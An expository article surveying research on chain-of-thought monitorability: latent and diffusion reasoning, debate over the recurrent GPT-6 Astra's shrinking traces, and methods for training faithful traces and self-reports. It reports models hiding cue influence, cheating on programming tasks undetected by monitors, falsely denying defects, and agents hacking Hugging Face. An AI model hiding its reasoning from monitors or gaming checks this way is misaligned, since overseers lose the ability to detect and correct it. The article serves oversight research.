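*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post of September 2026, explains that a looped model is as restricted as a standard one between one token and the next, because only the written token returns from the top layer to the bottom. Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, removes this restriction by feeding the last layer's activation vector back into the first layer as the next input, instead of picking a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate steps stay in vectors that nobody sees.

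On the triangle problem, for example, a latent model could pass on a vector that represents the third side, 13 cm, and write only the answer, 30 cm.

Looping multiplies a model's depth by a fixed number, however long the model reasons, whereas in Coconut depth grows with every latent step. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that 1,000 latent steps would make the computation 1,000 times as deep as a single forward pass, which for the 100-layer model would be a depth of 9 million. Training also adjusts each vector to be useful to the steps that follow, without pushing it to resemble words or mean anything to a person.

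A model can combine latent reasoning with visible text. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues writes a token at every step and also passes its last layer's activations to the next step. Its trace looks like any other, but the activations form a second channel that a reader can't see. According to Raschka, a version with 1 billion weights wrote shorter traces on a mathematics test without losing accuracy, though this effect disappeared after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. In another design, abstract chain of thought, the model writes symbols that have no meaning in any human language. Sheffield and colleagues treat these visible symbols as unreadable.

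### Revising many words at once

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, which Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, examined in detail, works on a "canvas" of 256 tokens at a time:

1. The software fills the canvas with random tokens.
2. The network reads the prompt and the whole canvas, and computes the probability of every possible token at every position.
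3. The software keeps tokens the network is confident about and puts new random tokens in the other positions.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to 48 times, though 12 to 16 are usually enough.
5. The finished canvas becomes part of the prompt for the next one.

Each position also passes a vector from one round to the next. A list of numbers represents each token at the network's input, and the vector is the average of these lists, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If (1, 0) stood for the digit 8 and (0, 1) for the digit 9, and the network gave them probabilities of 40% and 60%, the vector would be (0.4, 0.6). The next round would receive both candidates, although the canvas can show only one.

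A diffusion model's finished text can include a chain of thought, but the order of the text doesn't show which part the model produced first. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. After four rounds, its leading answer was 9. It then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In a standard model, reasoning that comes after the answer can't have helped to produce it.

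*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that on easier problems the model's answer often settled before the reasoning that appears above it. Replacing much of that reasoning with random tokens rarely changed these answers. On harder problems, the answer tended to settle only after the reasoning had.

DiffusionGemma's serial depth depends on whether people can read what passes between rounds. The upper bound is 608,016 if they can't and 23,571 if they can, which are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound for the standard Gemma model it is based on. Diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens from round to round. Sheffield and colleagues consider these tokens readable, so the depth stays low, but they expect the half-finished drafts to be harder to follow than an ordinary trace.

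### What researchers could decode

Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma needs anything in its vectors besides a few likely tokens. They removed the information about every token with a probability below 3%, and the model did as well as before on mathematics, science and programming. The remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final text. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of them had the same or a similar meaning to a token that ended up at or near that position.

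Keeping only the most likely token at each position lowered the scores. The Alignment Forum post attributes most of this loss to the sampling procedure, which could get the model stuck repeating one token. With more rounds and a gentler sampling procedure, one token per position was enough.

The drafts can also reveal steps that the final text leaves out. Engels and colleagues had the model continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, but write "Gold" in place of a 3 at the end of any number. 13 becomes "1Gold", for example, but the model still needs the 13 to work out the next number. In successful attempts, it often wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 appeared in the drafts but not in the final text. Engels and colleagues chose this task to look for such a step,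 so the result doesn't show how often steps go missing in ordinary use.

The post's researchers also altered the vectors. They asked the model to pick a letter and then write the one three places later in the alphabet, and it normally wrote G and J. They then raised the probability of H in the first position while keeping G the most likely letter. One round later, some of the probability in the second position had moved from J to K. The model was therefore calculating with a candidate that it never wrote. It could do this for several letters at once, but the researchers didn't find this effect when the task was to multiply by three.

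In another test, DiffusionGemma had to write a sentence whose words read the same in reverse order. It began with a phrase about falling leaves and switched after a few rounds to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had been gaining probability in the vectors before it appeared on the canvas. The researchers could prevent the switch by removing that phrase's words from the vectors. They found no case in which the vectors carried out complex reasoning that people couldn't read.

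Engels and colleagues also ran OpenAI's monitorability suite and found that DiffusionGemma's text was about as informative as Gemma's. But most of its responses on these tests covered many canvases, and it writes canvases in order from left to right, like a standard model.

DiffusionGemma's vectors are unusually easy to read because each one is built as a blend of words and the model began as an ordinary Gemma. The vectors in Coconut and in CODI, a model trained to compress its written steps into vectors, have no such link to words. Still, Engels and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that decoded latent reasoning steps with the logit lens and changed the models' behaviour in the expected way by altering activations. According to the Alignment Forum post, CODI has not yet outperformed models that reason in words. If latent models become more capable, their vectors may become harder to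 read. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read even in a model like DiffusionGemma, and Sheffield and colleagues expect decoding to work less well as models grow.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the difference to shorter traces, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. More of Astra's traces are also empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length from the two models, most of the difference disappeared.

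The gap didn't close on every test. In one, the prompt for a health question included the patient's own opinion. This shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of the opinion. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the traces would have missed that evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics without a reasoning trace. It measured a no-reasoning time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute could generally understand Astra's traces, but they were more compressed than earlier models' traces and contained more unclear phrases.

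The news site The Information reported two days before Astra's release that the model uses looping, also called recurrent depth. Within hours, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons unrelated to architecture. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of looping, and that OpenAI referred back to his statement when asked for details.

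A few days later, Pachocki gave his reasons in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise much of that text. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. Better initial training has also made them much more capable without any written reasoning. OpenAI's study of November 2026 later examined this capability in more detail.

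### A step towards unreadable reasoning, or just more layers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote after the first report that Astra's architecture "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a review on LessWrong, quotes his reasons. Greenblatt accepted that the looping seemed limited and that Astra still depended on written reasoning. He worried mainly that developers would keep increasing the depth until models reasoned almost entirely in activations. He had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' traces.

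Pachocki's statement did not settle the matter for Greenblatt, because OpenAI might have chosen a low number of loops that it could easily increase. He wanted to know whether Astra would perform better with more loops, and whether its design made it natural to add many more in future models.

Raschka doubts that looping hides much of Astra's reasoning. A model that runs 22 layers twice does about as much computation per token as one with 44 different layers, and few people would say the second model hides its thoughts. He also sees shorter traces as a normal result of progress. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it has fewer to correct in writing. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, needs 80% more tokens to do about as well, but hardly anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because of this.

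Raschka is right that a loop adds as much serial depth as an extra layer, but he is comparing models of equal depth. Greenblatt's concern is that looping makes greater depth easier to reach. Huginn's users can double the number of loops in the finished model by changing a setting, which a developer can't do with layers. It is uncertain how far this can go. Nanbeige's developers settled on two runs because a third improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

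The comparison of Luna and Sol doesn't settle the question either, because a shorter trace could mean that the model made fewer false starts, in which case the reader loses little, or that it took more steps without writing them down. But in OpenAI's earlier tests, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was usually easier to monitor than an equally able larger one, which suggests that the lost text matters to a reader.

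### Separating looping from general ability

Tomek Korbak, who studies monitoring at OpenAI, attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to its architecture. Sheffield and colleagues reply that the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Astra differs from Sol in many ways, so comparing the two can't show who is right.

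A controlled experiment could. Suppose a developer trained three models on the same kind of data:

| Model | Different layers | Runs per token | Layers of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Looped | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Deep | 120 | 1 | 120 |

The developer would train the shallow model for longer, until all three models solved the same share of problems when they could write a trace. The developer would then test them with planted cues and by having them answer without a trace. If only general ability matters, all three should write equally informative traces. If Raschka is right that looping works like extra layers, the looped and deep models should give the same results, even if the shallow model's differ. If the looped model's traces left out more than the deep model's, the cause would be the repetition itself.

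With a model like Huginn, researchers could run an easier version of this test by changing only the number of loops and keeping the weights and training identical. The model would get fewer answers right with fewer loops, so they would have to limit the comparison of traces to questions it answers correctly at every setting.

Outsiders can judge Astra itself only from trends. The LessWrong review estimates that Astra's general ability would have given it a no-reasoning horizon of five to nine minutes. Its measured horizon was 31 minutes, which suggests that something else changed, unless Astra had seen the test problems. According to the post on Astra's recurrent architecture, data from openly available models suggest that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-reasoning horizon. The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings, so explaining it by depth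 alone would require about 2.3 times as many layers (1.3^3.1).

Pachocki's statement doesn't rule this out. "Within a factor of two" could mean anything from half to twice GPT-4's depth, so two models that fit the description could differ in depth by a factor of four. But the figure of 1.3 is uncertain, and according to the post, a loop should add less than a new layer does. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing the depths of Sol and Astra, along with Astra's direct-answer scores at different numbers of loops.

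OpenAI compared traces of equal length and found that Astra scores lower mainly because it writes less. The comparison doesn't show why Astra writes less, since either looping or greater ability could shorten a trace. Korbak has found that models that do well without a trace tend to be better at controlling what they write in their traces. This is compatible with looping, which would be one way to improve answers given without a trace.

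### A limit that comes in degrees

None of these designs fits neatly on either side of the distinction in Chalmers's second limit. A looped model does more of its reasoning in activations but still relies partly on its trace. A full-bandwidth transformer uses both its words and a hidden vector. Coconut can replace some or all of the written steps with vectors, and DiffusionGemma may write its reasoning before the answer on some questions and after it on others.

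It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the reasoning behind a particular answer went through the text. In the squaring example, a model with five loops might still write some intermediate results, and those would be evidence about its reasoning if it used them. For any model that writes at least part of its reasoning, Chalmers's second limit becomes a question of how incomplete the trace is. It remains a separate limit only when the text played no part in the answer.

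A user can also change the number of loops Huginn runs without changing its weights. If someone found that Huginn's traces at eight loops contained most of the steps in its solutions, that finding might not hold at 64.

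## Training traces to carry more of the reasoning

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't favour complete traces, so several groups have tried to train the trace itself. Their methods reward different things and therefore can repair different omissions.

### What ordinary training does to traces

Some improvement occurs even when training doesn't target it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics, programming and following detailed instructions. They rewarded only correct results and the right format, but the traces still became more informative in tests with planted hints. The g-mean² score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps of training, depending on the training tasks, and changed by −0.04 to 0.09 over the next 500. The early gains are somewhat overstated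 because they use the best score from any point in those first 300 steps.

Training on instruction following improved the traces most, even when it came after training on other tasks. Training only on science questions made one model's traces less informative on programming tasks. Improvements in ability did not reliably come with more informative traces.

Xiong and colleagues link the improvement to more predictable writing and more attention to the prompt, but they did not find that answers depended more on the trace. A model that attends more to the prompt may simply mention a hint more often.

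Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its trace in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a trace off after each token, had the model answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. The average difference is the trace's causal importance, and zero means the trace had no effect. They also measured sufficiency by checking whether a second AI model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

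After ordinary reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, the traces' causal importance fell on 19 and their sufficiency on 17. Where both were very low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the traces were probably unnecessary. This doesn't contradict the results of Xiong and colleagues, because a trace can reveal a hint without affecting the answer.

### Making the answer depend on the text

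One remedy is to hide the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had a model read a question and write a trace, then removed the question, so that the model had to answer from the trace alone. The reward compares the result with that of an untrained copy of the model:

reward = ln P(correct answer | trace) − ln P₀(correct answer | untrained copy's trace)

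If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 after the new trace and 0.2 after the untrained copy's, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. For comparison, the researchers trained another version that could still see the question when it answered:

| Test | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding lists of numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
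| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question reduced performance only slightly, except on MMLU, where the drop was larger, perhaps because those traces could not contain everything relevant in the question. On the addition task, the traces clearly became more complete. Before training, the model copied out the numbers and gave a wrong total. Afterwards it wrote running totals, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133. On GSM8K, the traces also helped other models predict the answer, including the much older GPT-2, so they were probably not in a private code.

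But hiding the question doesn't force the model to write its reasons. If the trace for the train question were only "Take the 9:10", the model could still answer from it. Viteri and colleagues argue that a model can't work out the answer to a hard problem while it reads the question, so it has to do the working in the trace. This is plausible for long sums but not for a recommendation that takes few steps. They aim for a trace that contains enough to produce the answer, and don't expect it to mirror the whole internal process.

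Another approach is to reward the effect of the written steps on the answer. FRODO, the method in *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), trains two modules on ordinary examples and altered reasoning to strengthen this effect. *CASE* (2026) pairs altered reasoning with the different answer that follows from it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) rewards answers that depend on individual steps, and *CRoS* (2026) bases its reward on scrambled traces.

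Yu and colleagues added causal importance or sufficiency to the usual reward for correct answers. Adding either one generally improved both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. They also showed the model a few traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 such traces raised causal importance at the end of training from about 0.05 to 0.4 and also improved accuracy.

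Neither measure requires a complete trace. Causal importance is highest when the answer becomes likely only near the end of the trace, so a model could score well by postponing the decisive line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can count as sufficient even if it omits necessary steps.

### Rewarding informative text

In Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much a trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt:

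I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z the trace, O the output, and H the uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend the 9:10 or the 9:40. Before anyone reads the trace, the uncertainty about the output is 1 bit. Half the traces give the 9:10 a 90% chance, and the other half give it a 10% chance. Reading either kind leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between trace and output is 0.53 bits.

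In training, the software samples several traces for the same prompt. It scores each output by comparing the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability across all the traces. If the 9:10 and the 9:40 each average 50%, and one trace raises the 9:10 to 90%, then recommending the 9:10 after that trace scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. Recommending the 9:40 scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. Weighted by their probabilities of 90% and 10%, these scores average 0.53, which is the mutual information. The actual reward uses natural logarithms and divides by the length of the output.

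Anwar and colleagues proved that a trace can't improve on the prompt as evidence about the output unless the mutual information is above zero. But a positive value doesn't show that the trace contains the reasoning behind the answer, because a copy of the answer, or a justification of one the model has already settled on, can also produce it. The value can also be zero when a trace includes relevant reasoning. If the model always recommended the 9:10 in the same words, there would be no uncertainty about the output to reduce, so a trace would get no reward for including the estimate of delays.

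In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger applied this reward in a separate stage of training, with no labels and no feedback from a monitor. They modified it to focus training on the least informative traces. They also limited how far the model's outputs after a given trace can drift from the original model's, which discourages the model from using old words with new, private meanings.

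They tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative:

| Earlier training | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for short traces | Share of the lost trace quality regained on GPQA-Diamond | 0% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning against a monitor | Share of cheating on programming tasks that a monitor detected | 1.4% | 37.4% |
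| Documents about concealing product defects and about monitoring | Share of false denials of a defect that a monitor detected | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For the first model, an AI judge rated whether each trace was understandable and contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The model regained more than half of the lost quality while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered less on other tests, with 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. Removing copied answers from the traces hardly changed the results.

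The method did not reduce accuracy much. When the researchers applied it to GPT-OSS-120B before anyone had shortened the model's traces, its score went from 50.4% to 49.6% on GPQA-Diamond and from 77.9% to 80.8% on AIME. Without the limit on drift, though, the model with shortened traces scored 27.4% on GPQA-Diamond instead of 46.6%, and its traces were almost four times as long.

What the new traces reveal is less clear. The researchers distinguish revelation, in which the model behaves as before but exposes its strategy, from replacement, in which it adopts a different strategy. On the programming tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 11% to 49%. Most of this gain came from new traces that would also have led the original model to write correct code. The training had mainly replaced cheating with honest work, although the remaining cheating also became easier to detect. When training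 replaces a model's strategy, the new traces reveal little about what the original model was thinking.

The same doubt arises in a harmless case. When asked which of ten statements about neural networks was true, the model with shortened traces wrote that H was true and many of the others were false. After the new training, it went through every option and gave reasons for several of its verdicts. The model may have made the same judgements before the new training without writing them down, or it may have started making them only afterwards.

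The researchers also applied Du and colleagues' measure of consequential steps. For the original GPT-OSS-120B, the share of traces with at least one such step rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which is within the margin of error.

### Rewarding traces that predict other answers

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a trace if another AI model, the simulator, can use it to predict how the model in training would answer an altered question. If the prediction is wrong, the model in training rewrites its trace, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

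In the first set of experiments, the original question contained a planted cue and the altered one did not. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influences that a monitor could detect from gpt-oss-120b's traces rose from 12% to 87%, with under 3% false alarms. In g-mean², that is a rise from at most 0.12 to more than 0.84. The traces didn't have to get longer, and in an experiment on MMLU their average length fell from 137 words to 133.

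One question came from a woman who had eaten a donut her husband was saving, and the prompt added that the user thought this was acceptable. Before training, the trace mentioned the user's opinion and described the matter as minor, but didn't mention that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the trace contained an argument that eating the donut was wrong, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". A thought log would contain both the model's own judgement and the goal of agreeing with the user.

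However, the training checks only that the answer changes when the opinion is removed. If the opinion had persuaded the model, the same sentence about adjusting its response would have earned the same reward. The new trace reports that the opinion influenced the answer, but its account of how could still be false.

The method also helped Qwen3-235B less with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Training raised the g-mean from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

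In a second set of experiments, an AI model wrote more varied alterations, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points on the sentence questions. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the trained model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its traces. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two sets of experiments. The training usually lowered accuracy on the original tasks by one or two points.

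An earlier method teaches the model directly to write about cues. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer without appearing in its trace. Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning Llama had written without the cue to say that the cue had changed the answer. The researchers then trained Llama on the edited traces.

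The first stage of training used two types of cue. On five other types, the share of influences that Llama stated rose from 8% to 43%. Turpin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers that followed a cue, and the model learned to follow almost every cue. The share of influences it stated rose to 94%, although stating them earned no extra reward. The researchers suggest that the first stage had made it easier for the model to learn to use cues by writing about them. A cue influenced the answer without being stated in 6% of all responses, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The first stage lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 70%.

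In Hase and Potts's comparison, their method raised the square root of g-mean² by 27 points and the earlier method raised it by 5.

### Consistency and completeness

The train example helps to separate these methods. Suppose a trace lists the two arrival times and recommends the 9:10, but leaves out the estimate that the 9:40 might be late:

| What the training rewards | Could this trace still earn the full reward? |
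|---|---|
| Answering from the trace alone | Yes, because it contains the recommendation |
| Dependence of the answer on the written steps | Yes, if different arrival times would change the recommendation |
| Mutual information | Yes, because it identifies the output |
| Predicting answers to altered questions | Not if an altered question guarantees that both trains will be on time, and the reader gets the answer wrong |
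| Stating planted cues | Yes, unless the estimate came from a planted cue |

The first three rewards make the text and the answer more consistent. They can also make a trace more complete when the answer takes many steps to work out, as with the running totals, but they don't require the model to state an attitude it can form in a few steps. The last two can make the trace mention an influence it would otherwise leave out, but only if the training includes alterations or cues that expose that influence.

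*Position* (2026) treats faithfulness as self-consistency. It proposes altering the factors presented as decisive in a trace and checking whether the model then behaves as the trace implies. This could catch a false reason, such as the cheaper fare, but it would miss factors that the trace never mentions, because the researcher uses the trace to choose what to alter.

### Whether everything should be written down

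Some researchers would like models' traces to reflect all of their computation. In 2026, Christopher Potts, Hase's co-author, argued against relying on this ideal. The forward pass that reads the prompt is already a rich computation, and so is each pass that produces a token of the trace. These computations could involve far more than anyone can read from the tokens. The supporters Potts had met did not expect to achieve the ideal completely, but some wanted to move towards it, for example by banning recurrent architectures. Potts would rather develop better tools for examining internal states.

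A trace only has to include the computation that matters. Readers don't need a record of every multiplication in the network, or of steps as simple as 2 × 2 = 4. Some important steps have to be written out anyway, such as those in a search of unknown length. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a fixed number of written steps isn't enough for such a search, so a strict limit on trace length would restrict the searches a model could write out.

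Developers could also reduce how much a model computes between tokens. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training models to end some forward passes early, especially for tokens that are easy to predict. In the squaring example, if every pass stopped after 20 of the 100 layers, the model would have to write 24 intermediate results instead of four. The other 475 results could remain in the activations, as could a suspicion that formed in the first 20 layers.

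The reply to Potts works best when people know in advance what matters. They can list the steps a reader needs in a long calculation, but not every suspicion or preference that might affect advice about medicines or loans. Anwar and his co-authors chose mutual information partly because it doesn't require them to name the behaviour they are looking for. But the measure uses the output as a substitute for what matters, and an attitude that affects every response to a prompt in the same way may add nothing to the score.

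Potts also considers a model whose answer is fixed before it writes anything. The model could still write an explanation, but participants at a workshop on monitoring generally thought this would be misleading, because the text would have played no part in producing the answer. They thought the trace should be empty. An empty trace would correctly show that the answer didn't depend on written reasoning, but a reader would still not know why the model gave that answer.

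## Training systems to report their internal states

Where a trace is empty or missing, developers could train the system to report its internal states as it runs. Chalmers calls this "just the thought-logging problem all over again". Several groups have since tried this training, mostly on language models that answer directly, and their results provide some evidence on whether he was right.

### How a measurement becomes a training example

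In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an "explainer" model to describe a "target" network, using training answers from existing methods of examining networks. The target's weights stay fixed. When a model explains itself, the explainer starts as a copy of the target.

Some of the training questions are about features, which here are directions in the activations. The explainer receives a direction as if it were a word in its prompt and has to describe what activates the feature. If the feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". To test a description, another model reads a text and predicts from the description alone how active the feature will be at each word. Suppose the feature's activity on "Tokyo is near Yokohama" is 9, 0, 1 and 8. Given "city names", the model might predict 10, 0, 0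 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the real values. Given "first word of a sentence", it might predict 10, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of only 0.64.

Other questions are about the effects of changing a model's activations. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Li and colleagues ran the prompt again, replaced the activations at one word in a block of layers with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed to "Italy". The explainer had to predict the result from the prompt, the location of the change and the replacement vector.

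To study the effects of the input, the researchers again used planted hints. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions, asked each question with and without the hint, and trained the explainer to predict whether removing it would change the answer and, if so, to what.

### Which model explains best

Li and colleagues tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores shows how closely the models' descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. The second shows how well their descriptions of whole activation vectors, which were not in the training data, predicted when similar activations would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

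| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after matching its activations to the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer, copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or a much larger Llama, with 70 billion weights, explained it. But the earlier release explained the target just as well, so the explainer didn't have to be the same model. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains the target better when their activations are similar. In support of this, the Llama improved a lot once they had trained a conversion between its activations and the target's.

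With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen also did clearly better on the other questions than a Llama trained on the same examples. Qwen predicted the exact result of replacing an activation 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. For removing a hint, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% and 8.9%. The untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen questions on which this happened about half the time.

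Self-explanation also needed fewer training examples. When trained on 0.8% of the features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for matching the reference descriptions, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

When a model is trained to report on itself, the labels describe its behavior before training, but training may change that behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with Qwen3-8B. Suppose the model originally answered A with a hint and B without it, so the label is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the accurate report is that removing the hint would not change the answer.

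Guo and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's answers close to the original ones, then looked at cases where the answers had changed anyway. The reports matched the new behaviour in 79% of these cases on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the reports fitted the original model better than the current one. When Guo and colleagues copied activations between prompts, the model's answer and its report tended to shift in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. The reports therefore seem to draw on some of the activations that produce the answer, which a memorized description would not do.

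### Reporting behaviour, preferences and broken rules

Felix Binder and colleagues had tried a simpler task in *Looking Inward* (2024), training a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But a model could succeed by working out its answer internally and then reporting one property of it, such as its second word. Such a report would tell a reader what the model is going to do without explaining why it would do it.

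Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to report what drives their decisions. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options that differ in five attributes, and gave each character a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. Suppose Macbeth is choosing a flat, and his weights are 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. If we ignore the other three attributes, a flat that scores 0.9 on height and 0.2 on area is worth 60 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.2, or 46. A flat that scores 0.5 on height and 0.8 on area is worth −2, so Macbeth chooses the first.

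GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models were actually using from new choices, then asked for the weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer them from choices they had just made. The correlation between the reported weights and those in use was:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
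|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Training on correct reports also improved the models' reports about new kinds of decision, for which the researchers had not given them any preferences. For these decisions, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation researchers have found for people is about 0.80.

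Of the states in these experiments, these weights are the most like an attitude that a thought log would contain. But they are standing preferences that the models applied on behalf of a character, and an accurate report of them doesn't show what happened in any one decision. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that learning the preferences may have taught the models to describe them without introspection.

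An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can happen. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to certain prompts with arbitrary words. The model then became better at predicting its first word when asked, although the training had never included that question.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 went through ordinary reinforcement learning on various tasks, but a quarter of the time it was trained instead on its report, given after the task, of whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI wants its AI to confess to hacking and breaking rules*, explains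 that the model is rewarded for an honest admission and not penalised for the behaviour it admits.

A confession comes after the answer and is mainly about what the model did, which a grader can often check against a record of the task. If the model adds that it took a shortcut because it expected nobody to look, the record may not show whether that was the reason.

### Whether a better report is a sign of introspection

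*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two requirements for introspection in the strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely be affected by them. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer became unusually large. It would often be right, but it would not represent the network's own processing.

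Singh and colleagues argue that the advantage Li and colleagues found "follows from the architecture". A copy of the target receives activations in the format it already uses, whereas any other model must first learn to convert them. The larger Llama's scores before and after activation matching fit this account well. Jack Lindsey interprets the earlier self-prediction experiments similarly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He thinks models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, and that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing.

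An accurate report is useful to someone who wants a thought log, whether or not the model introspects. The criticism matters more for states outside the training data. A model with a general ability to examine its own states might be able to report new kinds of state, but there is no reason to expect this of a model that has only learned a conversion for one kind of question.

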